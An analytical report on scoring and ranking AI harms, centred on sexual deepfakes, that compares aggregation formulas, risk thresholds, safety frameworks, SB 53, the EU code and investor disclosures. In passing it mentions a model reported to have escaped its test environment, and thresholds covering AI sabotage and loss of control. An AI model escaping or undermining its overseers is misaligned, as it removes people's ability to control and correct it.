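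It is harder to establish whether a fabricated image does as much damage as a real one. A fake exposes nothing true about the victim's body, and she can deny that it is real. But much of what the interviewees described, such as not knowing who has seen the images or when they will reappear, doesn't depend on whether they are genuine. In the clearest experiment, reported in *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge deepfake videos. Labelling a video as fictional made non-sexual deepfakes seem much less wrong, but it did not have this effect on pornographic ones. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people agreed that deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. Both findings suggest that "everyone knew it was fake" is a poor reason for a low score, although neither measures what victims went through. A proper comparison would ask victims of real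 and fabricated images the same questions over time.

Some women respond by becoming less visible. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, the target of a pornographic deepfake in 2018, wrote that she had since become much more cautious about what she posted. A 2017 poll for Amnesty International surveyed 4,000 women in eight countries. Of those who had suffered abuse or harassment on social media, 76% had changed how they used it, and 32% had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The poll covered all kinds of online abuse, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sexual images. Posting less is also a milder step than leaving a job or declining to stand for office.

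Such withdrawal harms the public as well as the woman, since voters and readers no longer hear from her. The tracker has a category for democratic norms, but its second level starts at election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns, so one councillor's decision not to stand again would score 1.

### Whether psychological harm can be scored at all

The argument against scoring intangible harms is that the scores would reflect the scorer more than the harm. Hoffmann and Frase, whose annotators disagreed more over these harms, point out that the law is no more settled. Countries differ so much on what counts as libel that claimants look for the most favourable place to sue. A score for psychological harm based on a newspaper article could be little better than a guess, but averaging it with thousands of others would make it look like a measurement.

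Health researchers faced the same problem when they wanted to compare depression with malaria. For the Global Burden of Disease Study, Salomon and colleagues (2012) described two people with different health problems in plain language and asked respondents which was healthier. The surveys covered 220 conditions and reached about 30,000 people, in households in five countries and online. From the answers, the researchers calculated a disability weight for each condition, where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh (0.75). People in very different places broadly agreed on how bad mental illness is compared with physical illness.

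The weight is then multiplied by how long the condition lasts:

$$\text{healthy years lost} = \text{disability weight}\times\text{years with the condition}$$

In disability weights published in 2015, severe anxiety is 0.523 and moderate anxiety is 0.133. A girl with severe anxiety for six months would lose about 0.26 years of healthy life, about the same as a girl with moderate anxiety for two years. Duration affects the result as much as intensity does, but the tracker's scale does not include duration.

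A weight can be wrong even if people agree on it. The same list gives a weight of only 0.039 to the long-term loss of a leg with an artificial replacement, less than a third of the weight for moderate anxiety, and many amputees would dispute that. Disability weights also cover only ill health. A woman who is humiliated in front of her colleagues but never becomes ill would lose no healthy years, so the method can count psychological harm but not dignitary injury.

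Courts assign monetary values to humiliation. In *Vento* (2002), the English Court of Appeal set three bands of compensation for injury to feelings caused by discrimination, with the lowest for isolated incidents and the highest for long campaigns of harassment. In 2023 the High Court in London awarded about £97,000 to a woman whom a man had secretly filmed naked before posting the images on a pornographic site. Of this, £60,000 was for the injury itself and the rest was for financial losses. The same year, a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former partner had posted intimate images of her. That award included $200 million for mental anguish, more than 2,000 times the £60,000 awarded in London for a broadly similar wrong. Some of the gap comes from differences in the facts and the legal systems, but the English judge also had guidelines and earlier awards to work from, while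 the jury had far more freedom. How reliably courts value a harm seems to depend more on shared reference points than on the nature of the harm.

The English judge also had medical evidence. Psychological harm is not especially hard to measure when someone can question the victim. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has nine items scored from 0 to 3. In its original validation, 88% of patients with major depression scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. The tracker's model has only news reports, so its difficulty with psychological harm is largely due to missing information, which a finer scale or a better model would not supply.

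Since 2022, US federal law has let people whose intimate images were disclosed without their consent sue for $150,000 instead of proving actual damages. Congress wrote the law with real images in mind, but a database could likewise presume harm by setting a minimum psychological score for certain acts, which editors could raise when a report gave more detail. The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary and too high for some victims, but the present rule is also arbitrary, because it treats psychological harm that the press doesn't report as negligible. At the least, the tracker could add a "not stated" value to its psychological category and keep level 1 for incidents in which a source gives some reason to think the victim was unharmed.

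## How totals, rates and weights change the ranking of harms

An analyst who knows how many people a harm reached and how badly it affected each of them can reasonably combine these into one figure in several ways. The choice of method can determine which harm ranks first. Adding up the effects favours harms that reach many people, while other methods favour harms that fall on one group or do great damage to each victim.

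### Four formulas

Let $s_i$ be the severity of a harm to person $i$ during one year, with 0 for anyone it didn't affect, and let $N$ be the size of the population. The simplest figure is the total burden:

$$T=\sum_i s_i$$

Dividing the total burden $T$ by the population $N$ gives the average burden per person, $T/N$. Within one country, this average ranks harms in the same order as the total because $N$ is the same for every harm, so it is mainly useful for comparing countries or years.

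The burden in the worst-hit group is the highest average in any group on a list $G$, where group $g$ has $N_g$ members:

$$W=\max_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}s_i$$

The analyst first has to list the groups to compare. If the list contains only men and women, a harm that falls on teenage girls will look much milder than it is for them.

The last figure is a weighted sum that counts severe individual losses more than proportionally:

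$$P=\sum_i s_i^{\,k}\qquad\text{with } k>1$$

If $k$ is 2, one person's loss of 10 counts as much as a hundred people's losses of 1.

### Two hypothetical harms

Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes 30,000 teenage girls. Harm A is a billing error by a company's AI system, which affects 1% of everyone at severity 1. Harm B is a sexual deepfake, which affects 2% of the teenage girls and nobody else, at severity 10. These numbers are invented. The scores treat one deepfake as ten times as bad as a billing error, a ratio many people would call far too low.

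| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 10,000 | 600 |
| Severity for each victim | 1 | 10 |
| Total burden | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Average burden per head | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Burden per head in the worst-hit group | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Sum of squared severities | 10,000 | 60,000 |

A ranks first on the total and the average. B's burden in the worst-hit group is 20 times A's, and its sum of squares is six times A's. B's two leads have different causes, which become clear when each harm falls on different people but its severity and number of victims stay the same.

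| | Harm A, all victims teenage girls | Harm B, victims spread evenly over the population |
|---|---|---|
| Total burden | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Burden per head in the worst-hit group | 0.33 | 0.006 |
| Sum of squared severities | 10,000 | 60,000 |

B's sixfold lead on the sum of squares comes entirely from severity, because it would be the same if the victims were not girls. The sum of squares therefore doesn't show whether a harm falls on one group. If harm A affected a third of all teenage girls and nobody else, its sum of squares would be the same as if it were spread over the whole population.

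B leads A on the worst-hit group measure partly because it is concentrated on teenage girls, who are one thirty-third of the population. If B were spread evenly, its figure would fall by a factor of 33, from 0.2 to 0.006. The lead also depends on severity, because a teenage girl is only twice as likely to suffer B as A, but B is ten times as severe. If the two harms were equally severe, the lead would be only twofold.

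Changing the severity score or the exponent can reverse the ranking. B leads on the total if its severity is above 16.7. At a severity of 10, it leads on the weighted sum for any $k$ above about 1.22. When severity is squared, lowering B's score from 10 to 5 cuts its figure from 60,000 to 15,000, and lowering it to 4 puts A ahead. Squaring roughly doubles the proportional effect of a small error in a severity score.

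This is a serious problem because severity scores are seldom accurate enough to square. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different ratings. Its method uses only the order of the severity levels and measures how unevenly incidents of each kind are distributed across them. Among annotated incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, political and physical harms had the highest "concentration", and the paper concludes that these need urgent attention.

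Concentration here means that incidents cluster at certain severity levels, whether or not the victims belong to one group. The same applies to the indices that Giudici and colleagues calculated from the MIT tracker. The tracker's June 2026 export has fields for the number of people affected and the alleged harmed parties, but the indices use only the severity ratings. Both methods would give the same result if every teenage girl in harm B were replaced by a middle-aged man.

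Another option is to combine several figures with explicit weights. *SHARP* (2026), a method for assessing social harms from language models, measures four dimensions of harm and multiplies the results by weights that a policymaker chooses. Because measuring and weighting are separate steps, readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

Weights are hard to interpret, however, when the figures have different units. Suppose an analyst divides B's figures by A's. A then scores 1 on both the total and the worst-hit group, while B scores 0.6 and 20, so B ranks first if the worst-hit group gets a weight above 2%. If the analyst divides A's figures by B's instead, A scores 1.67 and 0.05, and B ranks first only if the weight is above 41%, although the facts and the formula are the same. A policymaker who gave concentration a weight of 10% would therefore have to specify which harm's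 figures were the divisor.

### Limits on individual and societal risk

Engineers faced a similar choice over chemical plants and power stations. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets limits on both the risk to any one person and the risk of many deaths at once.

The upper limit on individual risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable. The societal limit applies to a single major industrial site, where HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely more than once in 5,000 years.

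Both limits are needed, because a site can breach one without breaching the other. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and there is a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them. The average resident's risk is 1 in 80,000 a year, well within the individual limit, but the plant breaches the societal one. Now suppose a smaller site endangers only the occupant of one cottage, who has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed each year. An accident there could not kill large numbers of people, but the occupant's risk is twice the individual limit.

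HSE also describes a concentrated risk that a national average hid. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year, below the "broadly acceptable" level. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks on heating systems, and their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity about annual checks, and says that such concerns in effect override the averages. HSE doesn't give a figure for the tenants' risk. If all of the deaths had been among 0.66% of the population, that group's risk would have been at the 1 in 10,000 limit.

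HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to a hazard, to avoid relying on averages. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance on whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", HSE tells staff to consider both kinds of risk and to judge individual risk for hypothetical people at greatest risk. HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the 2001 framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

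A regulator could treat AI harms in the same way by setting a maximum burden for any listed group and ranking the harms below that maximum by their totals. With a maximum of 0.1, harm B would get attention first although its total is smaller. This would avoid the need to choose a weight for concentration, but somebody would still have to choose the maximum. HSE based its societal limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. No comparable decision exists for humiliation or lost schooling.

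The analogy is imperfect in other ways. HSE's numbers cover only deaths, and its societal limit covers many deaths in one event, so it would not cover Harm A's 10,000 billing errors, each affecting one person, however large their total. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person. It also says its limits "rarely bite", because hazards that put individuals at such high risk usually cause public concern before anyone calculates the risk.

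### Whether concentration should count

HSE explains the disagreement behind its two limits as one between equity-based and utility-based criteria. An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE reports the objection that this can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, alarm the public and spend more than the benefits justify. A utility-based criterion compares costs with benefits and sets no upper bound on the risk one person may have to bear.

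The economist John Harsanyi gave the utilitarian side a mathematical basis in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that individuals and society both choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual welfare, and an impartial person will weight everyone equally. On this view, 10,000 small harms can be worse than 600 large ones, and the fact that all 600 victims are girls does not make those harms worse.

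But the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is of welfare, not severity scores. If an incident scored 10 is a hundred times as bad for the victim as one scored 1, squaring the scores only corrects the scale. A utilitarian could therefore accept the sum of squares and rank B first.

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's losses. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He argued that the numbers alone give no reason to save the five, because nobody suffers the sum of five people's losses. Most philosophers reject that conclusion. T. M. Scanlon defends a less extreme view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a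 World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

Scanlon also suggests that numbers may matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be compared with the larger one. Harm B would clearly come first if A were a trivial annoyance, but the ranking would be much less obvious if A cost each victim a month's rent. Alastair Norcross had already argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough small harms can outweigh a death. He pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept the higher one for convenience.

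Among philosophical views, the weighted sum is closest to the priority view, which Derek Parfit described in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). It holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In the formula, however, $s_i$ measures the size of one loss, not how well off a person is over their whole life. A famous actress and a girl in foster care might get the same score for a deepfake, but the girl's case would count for more under the priority view.

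None of this supports giving a group extra weight as such. Taurek, Scanlon and Parfit compare individuals, and a girl's loss is no larger because the other victims are also girls. One argument that does apply to groups concerns risk before any harm occurs. In the example, every teenage girl has an expected burden of 0.2 from harm B, while nobody has an expected burden above 0.01 from harm A. Each girl therefore has a stronger complaint about a lack of protection than anyone outside the group, even if she never becomes a victim. The same reasoning supports a limit on individual risk.

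The other argument is that the harm spreads beyond the victim. Iris Marion Young wrote in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that violence against an oppressed group harms all its members, because they know they could be attacked for belonging to it. Paul Iganski's *Hate Crimes Hurt More* (2001) describes waves of harm that move from the victim to members of the same group nearby and then further away. Barbara Perry and Shahid Alvi's exploratory study, *"We Are All Vulnerable"* (2012), found some support for this. People who knew of violence against others in their group described reactions much like those of direct victims, including fear and changes in behaviour.

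If harm does spread from victims to the rest of their group, the burden itself should include it. In the example, 29,400 teenage girls are not victims of harm B. If fear of fake nudes makes each of them lose 0.14, perhaps by keeping her off a school team's web page, these losses add about 4,100 to B's total and put it ahead of A. They add only about 1% to B's sum of squares, because 0.14 squared is about 0.02. An analyst who uses squares to draw attention to women and girls would leave out almost all of the harm that spreads to the group.

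James Jacobs and Kimberly Potter, in *Hate Crimes* (1998), objected that other crimes spread fear too. A series of random muggings can frighten a whole city. Likewise, news of voice-cloning scams may make many elderly people afraid to answer the phone. Counting indirect harm for deepfakes but not for scams would bias the ranking. The 0.14 is also invented, and estimating the real figure would mean asking girls who have never been depicted in a deepfake what they have stopped doing.

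The strongest objections to giving concentrated harms extra weight concern people outside the group. A boy whose classmates make a fake nude of him may suffer as much as any girl, and extra weight for harms to girls would make his case count for less. Parfit's "levelling down" objection to equality also applies to the rate ratio. Suppose there are 30,000 teenage boys, and harm B reaches 60 of them as well as the 600 girls, a ratio of 10. If abusers then target another 540 boys, the ratio falls to 1. A ranking based on the ratio would show an improvement, although nobody is better off.

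The burden in the worst-hit group avoids this mistake because it stays at 0.2, but it does not reflect the 540 extra boys. The total does, rising from 6,600 to 12,000. This is a good reason to publish both figures and to use the rate ratio only to find out where a harm falls.

### Small groups and unstable rates

Publishing the burden in the worst-hit group creates a statistical problem, because a small group can look worst by luck. Suppose 100 schools each have 50 teenage girls, and every girl has the same 2% chance of becoming a victim in a year. The average would be one victim per school, but there is about an 83% chance that at least one school would have four or more, a rate of at least 8%. An official who looked for the worst-hit school would probably find one with at least four times the true rate, even though the risk was the same at every school.

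One remedy is to pull the rates of small groups towards the overall rate:

$$\text{adjusted rate}=\frac{v_g+m\,r}{N_g+m}$$

Here $v_g$ is the number of victims in the group, $r$ is the overall rate and $m$ controls the strength of the adjustment. With an overall rate of 2% and $m$ equal to 100, the school with four victims among 50 girls gets an adjusted rate of 4%. A region with 400 victims among 5,000 girls has the same raw rate, 8%, but its adjusted rate is 7.9% because it has far more data. The disadvantage is that the adjustment also pulls the rate for a small school with a real problem towards the average.

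A second approach is to test whether a group's excess is larger than chance would produce. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for databases in which reports arrive one at a time. It looks for subgroups, defined by any combination of characteristics, that are disproportionately likely to be harmed, and it corrects for the number of subgroups tested. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it found groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using a fraction of the data that first revealed them. The results are valid only if people's reporting meets certain conditions. Those conditions may not hold for image-based sexual abuse, so a difference in reporting could look like a difference in harm.

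The third option is to give no answer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends abstaining if the experts can't agree or if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. An analyst first has to phrase the question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For this abuse, the question might be how many girls aged 13 to 17 with photographs online are depicted in a sexual deepfake per calendar year. The analyst therefore has to name the group and the denominator. The framework's "Concentrating" category covers harms in which fewer people are exposed and the harm per exposure is steady or rising, which is different from concentration on a group.

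Refusing to publish unstable rates can hide a high rate of harm in the smallest groups. If a survey of 100 transgender teenagers found no victims, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, higher than the rate among girls in the example. HSE says it does not treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk". A sensible rule would be to publish the range of possible rates for a small group but leave the group out of the ranking. If the top of the range is above a regulator's maximum, that is a reason to collect more data by pooling several years or surveying more members of the group.

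### What incident reports would need to record

The four formulas need information that most incident records lack, and two recent proposals would add some of it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting schemes and offers its own template.

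| Information | Formulas that need it | Perset and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | All four | Optional | Optional, with users and non-users separate |
| Severity | All four | Mandatory, one label per incident | Mandatory description of the impact, but no scale |
| Differences in severity between victims | Weighted sum | Not requested | Not requested |
| Victims' sex and age | Worst-hit group | Optional list that includes "children" but neither sex | Mandatory free text, with no request for sex or age |
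| Size of the group | Worst-hit group | Not requested | Not requested |

The OECD framework requires reports to include the severity and type of harm, but not the number of people affected or who they were. A report on the Lancaster Country Day School case could be complete without mentioning that there were 60 victims or that they were girls. Severity is recorded as a label, from "hazard" to "disaster", so it can't be added up across incidents. Affected stakeholders were one of the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four source schemes, but reporting them is optional. A reporter could tick "children" and write "girls" under "other", but few people are likely to do this without a prompt.

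Optional fields tend to stay empty. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all records in the AI Incident Database have the core fields, including the harmed parties, but most lack the optional classifications. If the number of victims were mandatory, however, people who didn't know it might guess or decide not to report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the number of users harmed may be hard to establish at first, and suggest leaving it for a follow-up report. Their template also lets reporters mark a number as known, estimated or unknown, which would suit a school that has found six victims and expects to find more.

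Their separate count of non-users is useful for image-based sexual abuse, because the people depicted are rarely users of the tool. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template covers only the impact on users. If a boy used a tool to make such images of girls, a form like that would cover the impact on him but not on them.

Neither proposal would record how severity varies within an incident, which the weighted sum requires. If the 600 victims of harm B were 540 girls with a severity of 5 and 60 with a severity of 55, the average would still be 10 and the total 6,000, but the sum of squares would be 195,000 instead of 60,000. A form could record how many victims fell into each of three or four severity bands. The weighted sum also depends on whether the same person appears in several incidents. A girl depicted five times at severity 2 adds 20 to the sum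 if the analyst squares each incident separately, and 100 if the analyst adds up her losses first. Linking her records would require an identifier for each victim, which is too great a privacy risk for a public database.

The size of the group doesn't belong on the form, since a census supplies it for sex and age. A larger difficulty is that reported incidents include only a small part of all victims. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a language model that estimates how many victims or other instances of harm each database entry represents. For one question about chatbots and self-harm, its estimate for the 12 matching incidents in 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, almost all of it from two entries about broad patterns. According to the paper, non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now common enough to need prevalence surveys and data from platforms.

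Incident reports could still supply details that surveys rarely collect, such as how long images stayed online and how the school responded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)* suggests also recording the system's size and training data, and whether anyone audited it before release. Those details could help explain why a tool produced such images. To rank the harm, an analyst would still need to know how many girls and boys were affected and how severe the harm was for each.

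## Which harms reach the thresholds of safety frameworks, laws and company filings

Image-based sexual abuse falls below the priority thresholds in the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies and in California's law on advanced AI. The EU's code of practice mentions it but leaves each company to judge whether it is serious enough to act on. Most of these thresholds require mass casualties or very large financial losses, whereas sexual deepfakes harm many people a few at a time. Lawmakers have addressed the abuse through separate laws that apply even when there is only one victim.

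### The companies' safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer of the most advanced models sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI watches a capability most closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria, and sexual deepfakes meet some of them.

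| Criterion | Whether sexual deepfakes meet it |
|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes, if the harm counts as severe |
| Measurable: tests can track the capability | Yes for images of adults, but the law restricts testing with images of children |
| Severe: the harm could reach the scale above | Only if "grave injury" includes psychological injury |
| Net new: people could not do it at this scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, because sexual deepfakes were already common in 2019, though they now take far less skill |
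| Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate or impossible to undo | Yes, because copies can resurface for years |

Separate injuries could together meet OpenAI's severity criterion, because its definition does not require the casualties to come from one event. UNICEF estimated that there were 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries in a year. If one in 400 of them suffered a lasting psychological injury that counted as grave, the total would be 3,000. But OpenAI does not appear to read its definition this way, since the three areas it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

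Crossing one of these thresholds can delay training and increase the computing it requires. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability. The company also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they use. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, for reasons related to hacking and a model that had escaped its test environment. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds.

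Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, without setting a number of deaths. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and the automation of research. One refers to weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Sexual deepfakes could not meet any of these thresholds. Anthropic says its rules for users and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

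The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, AI systems that undermine human control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, the category that sounds closest to image-based sexual abuse, refers to models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a severe scale. A fake nude doesn't fit this description because it humiliates the person depicted without changing her beliefs.

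All three companies forbid sexual images made without consent in their ordinary rules for users. A user who breaks those rules can lose an account, whereas a model that crosses a threshold may not be released until the company has adequate safeguards. A policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) makes a similar division in its headings. It lists frontier models and the protection of young people under safety, and deepfakes under resilience, alongside education and changes in the job market.

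### California's 50-person threshold

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for later regulation, including California's SB 53. That law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

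The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as assault or extortion without meaningful human oversight. The Lancaster Country Day School case had 60 victims, enough to exceed the 50-person threshold if their distress counted as serious injury. It would still not qualify, because students directed the software. An AI agent that fabricated images and blackmailed people on its own could meet the conduct condition, since extortion is on the list, but it would also have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident.

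The law excludes this abuse mainly because of the words "single incident". The school cases that WIRED and Indicator found averaged about seven known victims each. At that average, the 1.2 million children in UNICEF's estimate would represent roughly 170,000 incidents, nearly all of them far below the threshold. The law has no provision for adding incidents together.

Companies can also describe the threshold in a way that makes it look higher. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, gives the example of "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injury. SB 53's $1 billion threshold counts only damage to property, so it would not cover a case like the $1.2 billion a Texas jury awarded a woman over intimate images, which compensated and punished a personal wrong.

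### The EU's code and the "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and that can spread widely and significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Image-based sexual abuse clearly affects fundamental rights, but it is harder to show that the risk is specific to the most capable models, because people can fabricate sexual images with small, old ones.

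Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice drafted by experts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination but not sexual imagery. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a longer list of risks for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary.

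The final text of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks. It also tells companies to look for others, and its examples include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A developer could therefore treat sexual deepfakes as a systemic risk, set its own limit for them and refuse to release a model that exceeded it. It could also examine the risk and conclude that it was not systemic. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed the code's safety and security chapter, so it had this choice. OpenAI's compliance document covers only the four compulsory risks.

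The AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction involving an AI system qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to one death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single fake nude could therefore qualify if it seriously harmed the victim's health or breached her right to privacy. But the duty to report falls on providers of "high-risk" systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the anonymous maker of a nudification tool is usually neither. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public, so they would not add to any open database.

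Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals better with harms concentrated on particular groups. It requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their effects on gender-based violence and on minors. Platforms must do this before anyone complains, and the duty doesn't depend on a number of deaths. The Commission used this law to investigate X over the Grok images. But the duty doesn't cover small sites or private chat groups.

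The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets no thresholds, because it advises governments and does not bind companies. It covers sexual deepfakes under the criminal use of AI-generated content, in the same part of the report as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reports a lack of systematic data on how common this abuse is. The report treats the abuse as an established risk of advanced AI, but the frameworks that companies write for the same models mostly leave it out.

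### The argument over high thresholds

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Both positions reflect an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Existential Risks* (2002). People usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but a catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave nobody to learn from it. Society can improve its response to sexual deepfakes after each case, however badly it treats the first victims, but it could not do so after an engineered pandemic that killed most people.

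Supporters of high thresholds can also say that other institutions already deal with abuse. The police can arrest someone who makes sexual images of a child, but nobody has an established procedure for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Richards and colleagues describe how this worked at Westfield. The US Justice Department said that existing federal law on child pornography covered such images, but could not name one prosecution involving AI. The local police struggled because nobody had recovered the images. Federal prosecutors have since brought cases, including the one in Rhode Island, so the department was right about the law. But the delay left the girls at Westfield with little protection.

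Critics dispute that present harms matter less than possible future catastrophes. In a 2023 statement on a proposed pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that attention to hypothetical future dangers ignores harm that companies are already causing, including an explosion of synthetic media that reproduces existing oppression. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. On her view, a threshold for single events could miss a catastrophe that builds up this way. Sexual deepfakes might contribute by driving women out of public life, though nobody has shown that they do so on a scale that would threaten society.

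The disagreement depends partly on whether attention to one kind of risk takes attention from the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in three survey experiments, published in 2025. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion but much weaker evidence about companies, where every test takes time from a safety team with a fixed number of staff.

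The case for high thresholds is a strong reason to keep a separate, demanding process for catastrophes, but a poor reason to have no release condition for sexual images. OpenAI accepted roughly 20% extra computing to monitor its most capable training runs, while testing whether an image generator will undress a photograph of an adult takes few resources. A company could delay a release over a failed test without changing its threshold for pandemics. The Grok images also weaken the claim that leading developers need not worry about this abuse because it comes from obscure tools. Grok is a mainstream product from a company with its own safety framework, and estimates of its output ran to about 3 million images in less than two weeks.

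### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about any "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A harm to people outside the company therefore belongs in a filing only if it could cost the company money, for example through a lawsuit or a fine. Some regulators and researchers want companies to report such harms even when they pose no financial risk to the company, a standard known as impact materiality.

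Allmendinger and colleagues tested how far the investor's standard leads companies to disclose AI harms. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to find passages that mentioned a risk from AI. They sorted these passages and 9,001 incidents into the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

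| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The undisclosed share depends on how closely a passage in a filing has to match the incident. It falls to 42% if a warning about any risk in the same broad domain counts, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Those 26% of incidents happened at companies whose filings had mentioned no harm from AI.

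Disclosure varied greatly with the type of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They omitted between 55% and 64% of harms involving discrimination, toxic content and privacy, and 42% of those involving fraud, scams and manipulation. The pattern fits the investor's standard, because a crash can lead to a recall, while no individual can easily sue over a weakened democracy. In 365 of the 951 cases where companies had disclosed the risk behind an incident, the passages named only the company as harmed.

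Incidents seldom changed what companies wrote. Only 23 of the 1,901 led to a revision that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm. Of the 972 recorded occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Most companies began at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The undisclosed share of incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies seem to have been reacting more to general interest in AI than to their own incidents.

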